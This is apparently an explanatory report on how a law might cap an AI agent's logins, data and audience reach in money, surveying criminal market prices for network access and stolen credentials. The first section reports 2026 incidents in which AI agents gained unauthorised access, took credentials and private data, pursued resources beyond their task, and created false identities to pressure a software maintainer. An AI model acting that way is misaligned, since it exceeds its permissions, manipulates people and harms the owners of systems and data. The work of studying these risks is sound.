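# Pricing AI agents' access, data and audience reach in money

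## What would a money cap on an AI agent's holdings have to price?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and networks. GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that the term has no universally agreed definition. In its example, a customer-service chatbot answers a question about an order, while an agent works with other software to process the return. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually make an agent by adding memory, a computer interface and a web browser to a general-purpose model. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and would be accountable for what it does.

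The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), points out that an agent needs credentials, accounts and systems to do anything useful, and sometimes payment details too. A legislator worried about how much an agent might gather as it works could propose a cap, meaning a legal upper limit on the total an agent may hold. Money is easy to count towards such a limit. Logins, files and followers are harder to count, and the obvious way to include them is to convert them into money. Network access, personal data and social-media accounts do have market prices, though some of those markets are criminal. Whether those prices are good enough to base a legal limit on depends first on what exactly the law would be pricing.

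### What an agent can hold

An agent owns nothing. *The Agent Economy* (2026) observes that machine agents have no legal status of their own and cannot enter binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor them. An agent's "holdings" therefore have to mean whatever it can use without further permission, regardless of who owns it. Its non-financial holdings are those that are neither money nor financial assets. Three classes of these matter here.

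Access is the ability to get into a system, usually with a credential such as a password, key, token or session cookie (the small file that keeps a browser logged in). An agent that handles a company's invoices, for instance, holds a password to the accounting system.

Stored data is information that the agent has kept and can use again. An agent that tidies a mailing list may end up with a file of 50,000 customer names and addresses.

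Audience reach is the number of people an account or channel can show a message to. If a shop lets an agent run its social-media account with 20,000 followers, the agent can reach up to 20,000 people.

These categories overlap. The password to the shop's account is both access and audience reach, and a login to a customer database lets an agent consult records it has never copied. A cap would need a rule for counting such things only once. The list is also incomplete. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes computing resources, sources of information and channels of influence, alongside financial resources, among the things a power-seeking system might try to gain. Computing power is easy to price because cloud companies rent it at published rates.

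The theoretical argument for a cap is that more options rarely hurt an agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that free information never shrinks an agent's choices, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have done anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a parallel result for resources. If the agent's objective and surroundings stay fixed, adding free options while leaving the old ones intact cannot worsen the best result the agent can expect. This result is weak, because real acquisition takes time and can provoke a response, and the same paper stresses that a resource may be irrelevant or not worth what it takes to acquire. The result explains why an agent might have no reason to turn down a free login, but it does not show that agents in general will hoard logins.

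### Why a limit on money alone would miss it

In three incidents in 2026, AI agents obtained access, data or audience reach without, according to published accounts, paying for it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI agents under internal testing obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how, in late July, an agent under test there created false online identities to press a software maintainer into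 accepting its code, but the maintainer refused.

OpenAI and AISI had both relaxed the usual safeguards for their tests, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs, so neither case shows how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. None of the three cases centred on an agent with a large following, so audience reach is the least illustrated of the classes. OpenAI's case bears directly on accumulation, because some of its agents reportedly stopped working out what would help with their own task and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group.

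A spending limit would have detected none of this. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why with three constructed cases. In the first, a task has permission to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment is valid, the amount is right and the receipt matches the order, but the machine comes with an administrator credential that can act on outside networks. In the second, four aliases each sign up for a free worker when the permission covered only one, and the bill is zero. In the third, the agent gets a refund, but the credential keeps working.

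These are thought experiments, not reports from the field, but the logic is hard to fault. The price an agent paid for something is a poor measure of what it now controls, so a money cap on holdings would have to be quite different from a budget. In the twenty-dollar case, the cap would have to count the value of the administrator credential instead of the amount on the invoice.

The case with the aliases also raises the question of whose holdings to add up. If the law gave every agent its own allowance, a deployer could double its allowance by starting a second agent. Zhu and Wang's system groups all permissions that trace back to the same issuer and the same controlling party, so a new name does not reset the limit. A money cap would need similar grouping, probably at the level of the deployer.

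### The case for a single currency

The law can cap several unlike things by setting a separate limit for each (so many logins, records or followers) or by converting them all into one unit and limiting the total. Company accounts use a common unit when they put lorries, buildings and patents on one balance sheet. A common unit is practical for a regulator, who can compare a single total with the limit, and an auditor with the same inventory and price list should arrive at the same total. A deployer also gains some freedom, since an agent that needs a lot of access and very little data can use its allowance that way.

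The total is a simple sum:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, p_i$$

Here *i* runs over the *n* kinds of holding, *q* is the quantity of each and *p* is the price of one unit. The agent complies if *V* is at most the cap. The example below uses invented prices and a cap of $1,000.

| Holding | Quantity | Unit price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins to business software | 3 | $10.00 | $30 |
| Customer records | 50,000 | $0.01 | $500 |
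| Followers | 20,000 | $0.02 | $400 |
| Total | | | $930 |

The agent is $70 under the limit. If the price of a customer record rises from one cent to two, the total becomes $1,430 and the deployer is in breach, even though the agent has gathered nothing new. An inspector can check the quantities, so almost all the room for dispute is in the unit prices.

The units are also too coarse. "One login" covers the passwords to both a staff canteen menu and the payroll, so the price list would need many more lines than the table has. The formula also treats every unit of a kind as equally valuable and every kind as independent of the rest, although holdings may be worth more together than apart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that a resource's value depends on the alternatives to it and on the cost of obtaining and using it. A fifth password to a system the agent can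 already enter adds little value, but the formula adds its full price.

Separate limits would remove the need for a price list, but somebody would still have to decide how many records are as worrying as one login. A price list puts that judgement in one place where people can argue with it, which seems a real advantage provided the prices are meaningful.

### Four things "price" can mean

Suppose a thief has copied the email login of a clerk at a small building firm. The figures below are invented, but each is based on a reasonable way to value the login.

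The thief offers it for $100. This is the asking price, which is what a seller demands whether or not anyone pays it. Asking prices are the easiest to collect because anyone who can see the offer can record them, but they don't commit anyone to a trade.

A buyer bargains and pays $60, which is the transaction price. It is better evidence because someone gave up money, but usually only the two parties know it, and in a criminal trade neither has much reason to report it truthfully.

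If the buyer then lost the login, replacing it might take $300 worth of effort. This is the replacement cost, the cost of obtaining or building the same holding again. It depends heavily on who is replacing the login. The building firm can issue its clerk a new password in a few minutes at almost no cost, and it could do the same for an agent that held the login with its permission.

Finally, a cap would have to price the harm to the owner, which varies. The firm may lose $20,000 if someone uses the login to redirect a payment meant for a subcontractor, or nothing if the clerk notices something odd and changes the password that afternoon.

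Priced at $60, $100 or $300, this login is well under the $1,000 cap in the earlier example, but at $20,000 it is twenty times the cap. If a law specified only "value" or "market price", courts would have to decide which figure to use. A legislator trying to prevent damage would presumably want the last figure, which nobody can know in advance. The asking price is available today but is the least closely related to damage.

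Asking and transaction prices share another weakness in a thin market, where there are so few trades or traders that one of them can move the price. If three sales a month set the official price for a certain kind of login, a deployer with a large stock of those logins could arrange a few cheap sales to lower the measured value of the whole stock, leaving room to acquire more under the cap.

### Whether any law already does this

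No law, bill or published proposal appears to value an agent's non-financial holdings in money. This finding is based on published summaries of US federal bills and on research papers. It does not cover US state law or the EU, the UK, China or Singapore, where exceptions may exist.

The federal bills take other approaches. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which seeks national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes the same bill as a set of security standards for companies. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would make operators liable when they knowingly run an agent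 that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, and developers liable when they fail to build in reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. That bill addresses harm, so on this summary an operator whose agent had lawfully collected ten thousand logins and misused none of them would not be liable.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would, if anything, increase what agents hold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it would require certain platforms to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user". A summary of the draft from Warner's office (2026) adds a duty of loyalty to the user and restrictions on commercial use of the user's data. These limit what an agent may do with data but set no figure for how much it may keep. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In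 The New Congress* (2026) lists data centres, frontier model safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security as the likely subjects of federal legislation. That agenda may change, since Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that the shape of the new Congress's effort on AI was "as yet unclear".

Guidance from Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), limits agents by type of task. It advises individuals to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive work.

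Research proposals come closer to capping an agent's access, data and audience reach in money, but none of those discussed here does so. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes limits on an agent's wallet and on the size of its transactions. These limits are stated in money, but they apply only to the agent's money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would register each AI system and each data asset, tie both to an identifiable legal person, and check an agent's acts against its registered authority before they happen. Zhu and Wang limit what an agent may activate by count and by combination. For example, an agent might be allowed to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but never both. They argue that limits on separate quantities cannot express such a rule, which is also an objection to any cap that adds an agent's holdings into one total.

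The closest proposal to a money cap is probably in *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes the "A-corp", a kind of company that AI systems would run and depend on for resources. It argues that an agent with goals needs resources, so whoever controls those resources has leverage over the agent's choices. A money cap relies on much the same idea. But the leverage in an A-corp comes from control over the resources themselves, regardless of the market price of a login or a follower.

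A money cap on non-financial holdings is therefore a proposal under test, and no statute in the places examined imposes one. Its drafters would have no precedent specific to agents, although courts and tax authorities have had to value other things that nobody may lawfully sell.

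## What does access to an organisation's network sell for?

Criminals sell network access openly enough for outsiders to record the asking prices. Initial access brokers are criminals who break into organisations' networks and sell the way in, usually to ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026) says this saves the gang weeks of preparatory work and keeps the broker out of the extortion, where the risk of detection is higher.

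A broker typically sells a working login to a system that staff use to connect from outside the office. It may be a virtual private network (VPN), which links a remote computer to the company's internal network, or Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which lets a user operate an office computer remotely. Many brokers start with cheap stolen logins, test them and charge far more for the ones that open a corporate network, according to SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026). Much of the price is therefore for the testing.

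### How a broker prices a listing

Brokers have to attract buyers without alerting the victim. According to Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025), they usually leave out the organisation's name but give its country, industry and annual revenue, the type of access and the privileges that come with it. In one listing that Cyberint reproduces, a seller on a Russian forum asked $1,200 for remote access to an American corporation.

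Network access is sold at different levels of privilege. A domain user has an ordinary staff account, a local administrator has full control of one machine, and a domain administrator has control across the whole network. ZeroFox gives typical ranges of $500 to $5,000 for a domain user's credentials, $1,000 to $10,000 for local administrator access, and $50,000 to over $100,000 for access to a large enterprise or a critical sector. A listing priced between $1,000 and $5,000 could therefore be for either a domain user's or a local administrator's account.

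The victim's revenue supposedly affects the price most, because it gives a rough idea of how large a ransom the victim could pay. Cyberint notes that brokers tend to copy the figure from commercial databases such as ZoomInfo, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* says they use it to justify their asking prices. The evidence for a firm link between revenue and price is weaker than the agreement among security companies suggests. Comparitech's *Inside RAMP* analyses a leaked database from RAMP, a Russian-language crime forum, and finds that only 48 of 333 access listings stated the victim's revenue. It concludes that bigger targets command higher prices, but its table for those 48 listings includes no prices.

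On two forums, prices and victims' revenue moved in opposite directions. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that on the forum Exploit, the average revenue of the victims on offer fell from about $314 million to $58 million in a year, while the average price rose sixfold. On Breached, revenue rose slightly and prices halved. The samples are small (53 and 30 threads in the later period), so they don't refute the link between revenue and price, but a formula that priced access from the victim's revenue would have predicted the wrong direction of price change on both forums.

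Sources also disagree about whether the victim's country affects the price. ZeroFox says that brokers treat victims in North America, western Europe and Australia as premium goods. The security company Flare expected a premium for American victims on Exploit, but its *Initial Access Brokers, Russian Hacking Forums, and the Underground Corporate Access Economy* (2023) reports almost none. With one extreme listing left out, the average was $3,186 for US companies and about $3,011 for the rest of the world. Prices differed more by industry, averaging slightly over $2,000 for access to manufacturers and slightly under $750 for access to retailers, although some industries in the comparison had as few as four listings.

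ZeroFox also lists persistence, meaning that access costs more when the victim is less likely to discover it. An AI agent that uses a login with its owner's permission doesn't need to avoid discovery, so this part of a broker's price has no obvious equivalent in a cap.

Many brokers auction the access. According to Flare, a listing normally shows a starting price, a minimum step between bids and a "blitz" price at which a buyer can end the auction at once. If a broker sets a starting price of $1,000 and a blitz price of $3,000, someone collecting data could correctly record the listing at either price. Flare averages blitz prices, whereas Rapid7 averages what it calls the "base price", presumably the starting price, so their averages would differ even if they had read the same posts.

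Some deals have no fixed price, and their value depends on a crime yet to be committed. Comparitech found buyers on RAMP offering brokers a percentage of the eventual profit, and Rapid7 also mentions revenue-sharing there.

### Why the published figures are asking prices

Researchers can read the advertisements, but buyers and brokers negotiate in private messages. KELA warned in *$1 Million is Just the Beginning*, which covers late 2020, that brokers were selling much of their access in private conversations. ZeroFox later found that the share of listings referring to private or encrypted messaging tools rose from 2.2% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025. According to Cyberint, the most trusted brokers may not advertise particular networks and may instead just invite buyers to get in touch. Public listings therefore probably underrepresent the sellers with the best reputations.

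In a press release, Rapid7 called its 2024 average of just over $2,700 the "average sale price". In its later analysis, it called the same average a base price, which fits how it collected the figure. A legislator relying on the press release could easily believe that buyers had paid this much.

### How one forum produced a fortyfold rise

In the second half of 2024, Rapid7 tracked three forums, Exploit, XSS and BreachForums (now Breached), and found an average base asking price of $2,726. Most sellers asked for less, and nearly 40% of listings were between $500 and $1,000, according to Rapid7's *Compromise for Sale* (2025).

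For the second half of 2025, Rapid7 added two more forums, DarkForums and RAMP. The average was $113,275, an increase of about 4,055%. Rapid7 lists a dramatic rise in prices among its key findings and remarks that brokers have become "much greedier". Further down, it says that DarkForums had an especially large effect on the numbers, and the breakdown by forum shows the size of that effect.

| Forum | Threads, second half of 2025 | In the 2024 sample? | What happened to prices |
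|---|---|---|---|
| DarkForums | 221 | No | Highest of the five by a very large margin |
| RAMP | 208 | No | Average of almost $6,400 |
| Exploit | 53 | Yes | Six times the 2024 level |
| Breached | 30 | Yes | Half the 2024 level |
| XSS | 18 | Yes | Too few threads to analyse |

Rapid7 doesn't state the DarkForums average, but simple arithmetic gives a rough value. Assume that all 530 threads carried a price and that the company took a plain average across them. Let *x* be the average on DarkForums and *y* the average over the 101 threads on the three older forums:

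$$\frac{221x + (208 \times 6{,}400) + 101y}{530} = 113{,}275$$

If *y* is $10,000, *x* is about $261,000. Any guess for *y* between zero and $16,000 (six times the overall 2024 average) keeps *x* between $258,000 and $266,000. DarkForums must therefore have averaged roughly $260,000, about forty times the figure for RAMP.

Without DarkForums, and again with *y* at $10,000, the average over the other four forums would be about $7,600, nearly three times the 2024 figure. The sixfold rise on Exploit suggests that some sellers did raise their prices, but most of the fortyfold increase comes from adding DarkForums to the sample.

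The assumptions behind this estimate are shaky. Rapid7's percentages imply that only about 336 listings stated a privilege level and about 430 an access type, so some threads probably had no price either. If Rapid7 instead averaged the five forums' own averages, the DarkForums average would need to be above $500,000. Either way, only DarkForums can have raised the overall average past $100,000, because RAMP averaged $6,400 and the older forums contributed little.

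The high average price on DarkForums is surprising. Rapid7 describes it as a forum with fairly open registration, popular with newcomers, whose brokers sell low- to mid-tier access. RAMP was invitation-only and attracted more sophisticated criminals, so one would expect higher prices there. A few unrealistically priced listings on DarkForums are a more likely explanation than 221 sellers with access worth a quarter of a million dollars each, since six listings at $10 million each would more than account for the forum's average. Rapid7 doesn't publish the individual prices, so this is a guess.

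Larger victims alone can't explain the jump in average price. The victims' average claimed revenue rose 45%, from $2.232 billion to $3.242 billion, while the average price rose more than fortyfold. Victims listed on DarkForums also had far higher claimed revenue than those on the other forums. The revenue figures come from the brokers' own online research, and Rapid7 warns that they may be wrong.

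### A series that fell by two-thirds

Another average fell by 69% over roughly the same years. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, put the average price of access to a victim at $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 and $439 in the first quarter of 2026. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis published both figures in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman, 2026) cites Chainalysis's research for an average offer of about $671 in 2025, which is between the two.

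Darkweb IQ blames low prices on a glut of access. It says automation and AI tools have made break-ins cheaper, and malware has put huge numbers of stolen logins into circulation. The firm describes the result as an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning that much of the access on sale is hard to use. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* also quotes this remark. Darkweb IQ adds that verified access with high privileges still sells for more.

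ZeroFox also reports a fall from $1,427 in early 2023 to below $500 in early 2026. Two companies that collected their own data would be unlikely to both arrive at exactly $1,427, so the figures probably share a source, and ZeroFox may not independently confirm the fall. However, ZeroFox describes the figures as averages for lower-tier access, while Chainalysis presents them as averages for victim access in general. If ZeroFox's label is right, the series leaves out the expensive listings that raise Rapid7's average.

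ZeroFox also reports that median prices fell over three years for every type of access it tracks, and this finding doesn't depend on those two numbers. SOCRadar, however, wrote in July 2026 that access prices are climbing. It puts most listings in the low thousands of dollars but gives no earlier figures for comparison, so ZeroFox's account seems better supported.

### How both averages can be right

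Part of the disagreement may come from where the companies looked. Rapid7 counted 530 public threads in the second half of 2025. Darkweb IQ's monthly counts of privately offered access, reproduced by Chainalysis, total 4,401 for the same six months. Chainalysis doesn't say whether the price series covers the same private offers. If it does, the two companies were mostly pricing different goods.

The reports also differ on the size of the victims. Rapid7 believes that brokers are moving towards bigger organisations. Cyberint, which watched four of the same forums, found that companies with revenue of $5 million to $50 million grew from 53% of listings in 2023 to 60.5% in 2024. In ZeroFox's data, organisations with revenue of at least $100 million fell from 38.1% of listings in 2023 to 30.6% in 2025. A price series that includes more small companies each year will tend to fall even if brokers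 don't change their prices.

The choice of average also affects whether prices appear to rise or fall. In an invented market with ten listings, nine at $1,000 and one at $10,000, the mean is $1,900 and the median, the price in the middle of the list, is $1,000. A year later, the nine ordinary listings have dropped to $500 each and the tenth is listed at $100,000. The median has halved, while the mean has risen to $10,450, so the same listings could be used to argue that access was getting cheaper or more expensive.

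KELA reported that the mean price of network access rose from $4,960 in September 2020 to $6,684 over the last quarter of that year, while the median fell from $2,000 to $1,500. KELA said a few expensive offers had raised the mean and typical access still cost between $1,500 and $2,000.

Flare studied 72 auctions that brokers held on the Exploit forum between 1 May and 27 July 2023. The average blitz (buy-it-now) price was $4,699, but it fell to $1,328 when Flare removed the outliers.

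One listing, at $120,000, offered access to the internal systems of a major auction house. It accounts for more than a third of the total asking price of the sample, and removing it alone would lower the average to about $3,075. Flare's average of $1,328 also excludes other outliers, identified with a standard rule based on quartiles. The analyst finds the prices that cut off the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the listings, and measures the gap between them. Any price more than 1.5 times that gap below the lower cut-off or above the upper one counts as an outlier.

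With invented cut-offs of $700 and $2,500, the gap is $1,800 and the rule discards prices above $5,200. It would also discard prices below minus $2,000, but there are none. When prices are this lopsided, the rule normally removes only expensive listings, which lowers the average.

Leaving out the expensive listings makes sense for a company that wants to tell its customers what typical access costs. It is less suitable for setting a cap, because those listings may well be the access that a legislator worries about most. Flare noticed that its more expensive listings often involved unusual systems or particularly sensitive files. Excluding them gives a steadier number that reflects very little of the price of access to such systems, but if they are included, one seller's optimistic price makes up a third of the total.

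### A few sellers behind many listings

A single person can move the average by posting many listings, as well as by posting expensive ones. Two users wrote 78.8% of the RAMP threads that Rapid7 analysed, or about 164 of the 208. If their prices were typical of the forum and both doubled them, the RAMP average would rise from about $6,400 to $11,400, even if nobody bought anything. Rapid7 also found a very active seller on DarkForums who is probably one of these two users, so the data from its two largest forums may not be independent.

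The same pattern appeared earlier in Flare's sample, where the busiest seven of 31 sellers had posted about 56% of the listings. Among sellers with enough listings to compare, the average blitz price per seller ranged from $558 to $1,400, excluding outliers. Flare suggests that some sellers may specialise in certain industries or types of access, or may lack the reputation to charge more. The overall average price could therefore shift when different sellers are posting, even if no seller changes their prices.

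The market is thin, so arrests can cause such a change. One account was responsible for 19% of sales posts on BreachForums in the second half of 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and the authorities arrested the man allegedly behind it in February 2025. Rapid7 thinks the loss of dominant sellers like him probably explains why the forum's access threads fell by about 52%.

### What is known about completed sales

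KELA came closest to recording completed deals, by counting the listings that sellers had marked as sold. In September 2020 it traced over 100 offers, for which brokers asked more than $500,000 in total. Sellers marked at least 23% of these as sold, for almost $90,000. That was less than 18% of the total asking price, which suggests that cheaper listings sold more easily. In the last quarter of 2020, sellers marked 14% of listings as sold, for a total of $133,900.

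KELA acknowledges that these numbers depend on criminals updating their advertisements, and its totals are minimums. The numbers also presumably use advertised prices, which would not show any discount the buyer obtained. Still, they are some evidence that an average over all listings overstates what buyers spend, because that average includes listings nobody wants.

The leaked RAMP database contains 3,875 private messages from November 2021 to January 2024, which Comparitech says capture the actual transactions. However, Comparitech's analysis doesn't include a table of agreed prices. Its main example is a listing for a South Korean company with $16 billion in revenue, where one buyer opened a private conversation that ran to three replies. Comparitech calls this a complete negotiation but reports neither a price nor a payment. Someone with access to the messages could perhaps extract real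 transaction prices, which would be more useful than another survey of advertisements.

Academic research doesn't supply the missing sale prices. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), which studies the sale of infected devices and single online accounts, also records asking prices.

The remaining evidence comes from cryptocurrency payments, which leave a public record. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to initial access brokers in 2025, although it can't match most of this money to particular networks, and some of it came from brokers buying from one another. The total is still a useful check on the advertisements. Rapid7's 530 threads, at an average of $113,275, would come to about $60 million in six months, more than four times what Chainalysis traced to all brokers in a full year. Chainalysis expects its total to grow as it identifies more accounts, but it would take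 a very large increase to close the gap, so buyers probably never paid most of the advertised amount.

### Whose numbers these are

Every price series for network access discussed here comes from a company that sells security services or from a firm whose data such a company quotes. The companies choose which forums to watch, decide what counts as a listing and rarely publish the underlying data. Chapman makes a related point, that each of the industry's annual threat reports reflects the view of the organisation behind it. These companies also profit when customers feel threatened, but that doesn't bias the reported prices in one direction. Low prices sound alarming because anyone can afford access, and high prices because they suggest criminals are after bigger victims.

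Old prices are also sometimes republished as current. ZeroFox's May 2026 price table lists averages of about $2,871 for verified VPN access and $8,167 for domain administrator credentials. Around five years earlier, Security Magazine reported that Digital Shadows, another security company, had published averages of $2,871 and $8,187. The VPN figures are identical and the administrator figures differ by one digit, which looks like a copying error. ZeroFox credits the VPN figure to "cybersecurity researchers" without giving a date. Anyone who treated these as 2026 prices would be using numbers from before the glut that Darkweb IQ describes.

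Digital Shadows' average price for network access had fallen by 73%, from $7,100 to $1,923, by the first quarter of 2021, according to Security Magazine (2021). The companies' figures differ widely even for neighbouring periods.

| Who counted | Period | Average asked |
|---|---|---|
| KELA | Last quarter of 2020 | $6,684 (median $1,500) |
| Digital Shadows | First quarter of 2021 | $1,923 |
| Darkweb IQ | First quarter of 2023 | $1,427 |
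| Flare | May to July 2023 | $4,699 (without outliers $1,328) |
| Cyberint | 2023 | $1,979 |
| Rapid7 | Second half of 2024 | $2,726 |
| Rapid7 | Second half of 2025 | $113,275 |
| Darkweb IQ | First quarter of 2026 | $439 |

For 2023, three companies give averages between $1,427 and $4,699, and one of them also gives a figure of $1,328. Even if a regulator discarded Rapid7's second figure as an outlier, the rest would still span a factor of fifteen. The companies mostly agree that the bulk of advertised access costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Cyberint puts most listings between $500 and $3,000. That range may be the most dependable statement about this market, but it covers ordinary corporate networks in general and doesn't give the price of any particular network.

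The FBI seized RAMP in January 2026, and Rapid7 observed the forum's web addresses pointing to servers under the bureau's control. Nobody can repeat the 2025 count to check it, because the next average will have to come from a different set of forums. Rapid7's figure rose fortyfold within a year, mostly because the company had started reading DarkForums. If a statute had adopted that figure as its official price in 2024, the measured value of one network login would have risen fortyfold too.

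## What do individual logins, sessions and keys sell for?

Most credentials that an AI agent handles open a single account. Criminals sell these for a few dollars, far less than they charge for access to a corporate network. The evidence on these prices is also better than for network access, because academic researchers have copied hundreds of thousands of listings and, in one market, could see which ones sold.

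The simplest product is a username and password for one account, such as a video subscription. Sellers also offer infostealer logs. Each log contains the logins, cookies and browser details that malware copied from one infected device. The cookies and browser details let a buyer imitate the victim's browser, which can help the buyer pass security checks that a password alone would not. A newer trade is in the keys that programs use to access AI and cloud services.

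### The same login at several prices

*Malware Finances and Operations* uses about half a million listings from Genesis Market, a shop for infostealer logs that the FBI seized in 2023. The median asking price for everything taken from one device was $5, and 91% of devices were priced between $1 and $20. At another shop, which sold accounts one at a time, the median in a sample of 599 advertisements was $7. A single account was typically priced higher than a whole device, even though the average device on Genesis came with logins for 48 services.

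Logins probably sell for more individually because the seller has already checked which ones work and which are worth anything, while the buyer of a log still has to do that. The unit a price list uses therefore matters a great deal. Forty-eight logins at $7 each come to $336, but the same logins sold as one log come to about $5. A rule that valued each login at its market price would give the $336 figure, even though no thief would collect that much, because many of the accounts would find no buyer.

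Adding more logins to a log barely changes its price. The paper fits a straight line to the Genesis data:

$$\text{price} = 6.26 + 0.05 \times \text{number of services}$$

On this line, a log with 48 services costs $8.66 and one with 96 costs $11.06. The paper concludes that the number of services seems to determine the price, but most of both prices is a fixed $6.26 that doesn't depend on the number of services.

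Logins are even cheaper in bulk. *SoK*, Marjanov and Hutchings's review of academic research on stolen data, mentions auctions where bidding for hundreds of thousands of credentials opened at $100 to $400, well under a cent each. Many others are shared for free. *DarkGram* (2024) examines 690 Telegram posts that shared stolen logins and cookies, and about 19% of the files held 10,000 credentials or more.

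Some victims' logins were free in one place and for sale in another. *Malware Finances and Operations* found 2,116 Genesis listings with enough unusual websites to identify the victim, and 106 of them matched victims in logs that criminals had given away. The true overlap is probably larger, because this method can only match victims who use obscure sites.

The average price of a single account also depends on which kinds of account the market sells. For *Criminal clickbait* (2023), Madarie, de Poot and Weulen Kranenbarg collected 1,565 advertisements for stolen accounts from a dark-web market in the summer of 2019. Asking prices ranged from $0.01 to $3,877, with a mean of $13.57 and a median of $6. Of the advertisements, 1,146 were for pornography accounts and only 89 for financial ones, so the median mostly reflects the price of pornography accounts.

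Typical prices have stayed in roughly the same range for a long time. PayPal accounts averaged around $13 on forums between 2004 and 2007, according to Marjanov and Hutchings, who see a slight downward trend since then but warn that the studies aren't directly comparable. Only 14 of the 56 markets named in the research they reviewed appear more than once, and markets are closing sooner than they used to, so researchers can seldom track one market's prices for long.

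### A market where researchers could see sales

In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi (2023) studied an invitation-only Russian market, which they give a pseudonym. The market sold infostealer logs as "user profiles" and hid each profile once somebody bought it, so a profile that disappeared for good had almost certainly sold.

The study covered 161 days, from 21 January to 30 June 2021. The researchers' software recorded a random quarter of each day's new profiles and then checked for six days which were still listed. Customers could reserve a profile for 30 minutes, so the researchers did not count a profile as sold if it vanished and later came back. Outages and failed visits left 101 usable days, with 11,357 profiles listed and 1,193 seen sold within a day of listing.

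| | Listed profiles | Sold profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $21.32 | $25.96 |
| Starting price of the dearest 5% | $59 | $101 |
| Median price, Europe | $15 | $7 |
| Median price, North America | $18 | $21 |
| Europe's share of profiles | 62% | 44% |
| North America's share of profiles | 12% | 35% |

Across the whole market, the average sold profile cost 22% more than the average listed one, so a survey of listings would have underestimated sale prices. For Europe, it would have overestimated them, since the median sold profile cost less than half the median listed one.

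The columns differ because buyers chose the cheaper profiles from Europe and the slightly more expensive ones from North America. Haggling doesn't explain the gaps, since the market's only seller posted its prices and buyers presumably paid them. A regulator couldn't correct asking prices with a standard discount, because the median would have needed to be cut by 53% for Europe and raised by 17% for North America, in the same shop and the same months.

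Most listings did not sell during the period measured. Including estimates for the days the software missed, between 10.5% and 14.7% of profiles sold within the first day. About 58% of all sales happened on the first day, and hardly any happened after the sixth. If that proportion held throughout, perhaps 18% to 25% of profiles eventually sold, and nobody paid the asking price for the rest.

Even fewer advertisements recorded a sale on the market that Madarie and colleagues studied, just 116 of 1,565 (7%). The comparison is loose because a seller there could sell the same advertised item many times. Madarie and colleagues also found that the asking price had no effect on how many people viewed an advertisement.

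A survey can also over-represent unwanted goods, because a profile that sells within hours may never be recorded, while one that nobody wants stays listed for months. This may partly explain why the Genesis median is only $5. Genesis closely resembles the market that Campobasso and Allodi studied, since both supplied a browser extension for using the stolen profiles and prices on both ran from $1 to $350. If they are the same market, two careful studies of it found typical prices that differ by a factor of about three.

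The prices of sold profiles have weaknesses too. Sales to police or researchers would look like any other sale, and the software missed profiles that sold almost immediately. Some regional figures are based on very few sales. Profiles from Africa had the highest median sold price, at $35.50, but only four sold. In mid-May, the daily average for sold North American profiles briefly reached about $300.

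Campobasso and Allodi also built a statistical model of what buyers chose. The browser type and its cookies account for about 40% of the variance in purchases that the researchers attribute to particular features, the operating system for 17%, the wealth of the victim's country for 9%, the mix of credentials for about 6% and the price for about 3%. These must be shares of the variance the model explains, because the whole model explains only 27.8% of the total.

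Buyers may have cared so little about the credentials because most profiles already contained enough of them. The browser's large share may partly reflect the market's own extension, which worked with Chrome. Still, the result is a problem for a cap, because an inspector can count an agent's logins and sort them by type, but buyers in this market paid little attention to the number or type.

### What makes one login dearer than another

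Marjanov and Hutchings find that the price of stolen data depends on its type, its quality, how recently it was stolen, who the victim is and how easily a thief can turn it into money. For example, copies of a card's magnetic stripe and full sets of a person's identity details cost more than three times as much as plain card numbers, which are harder to turn into money.

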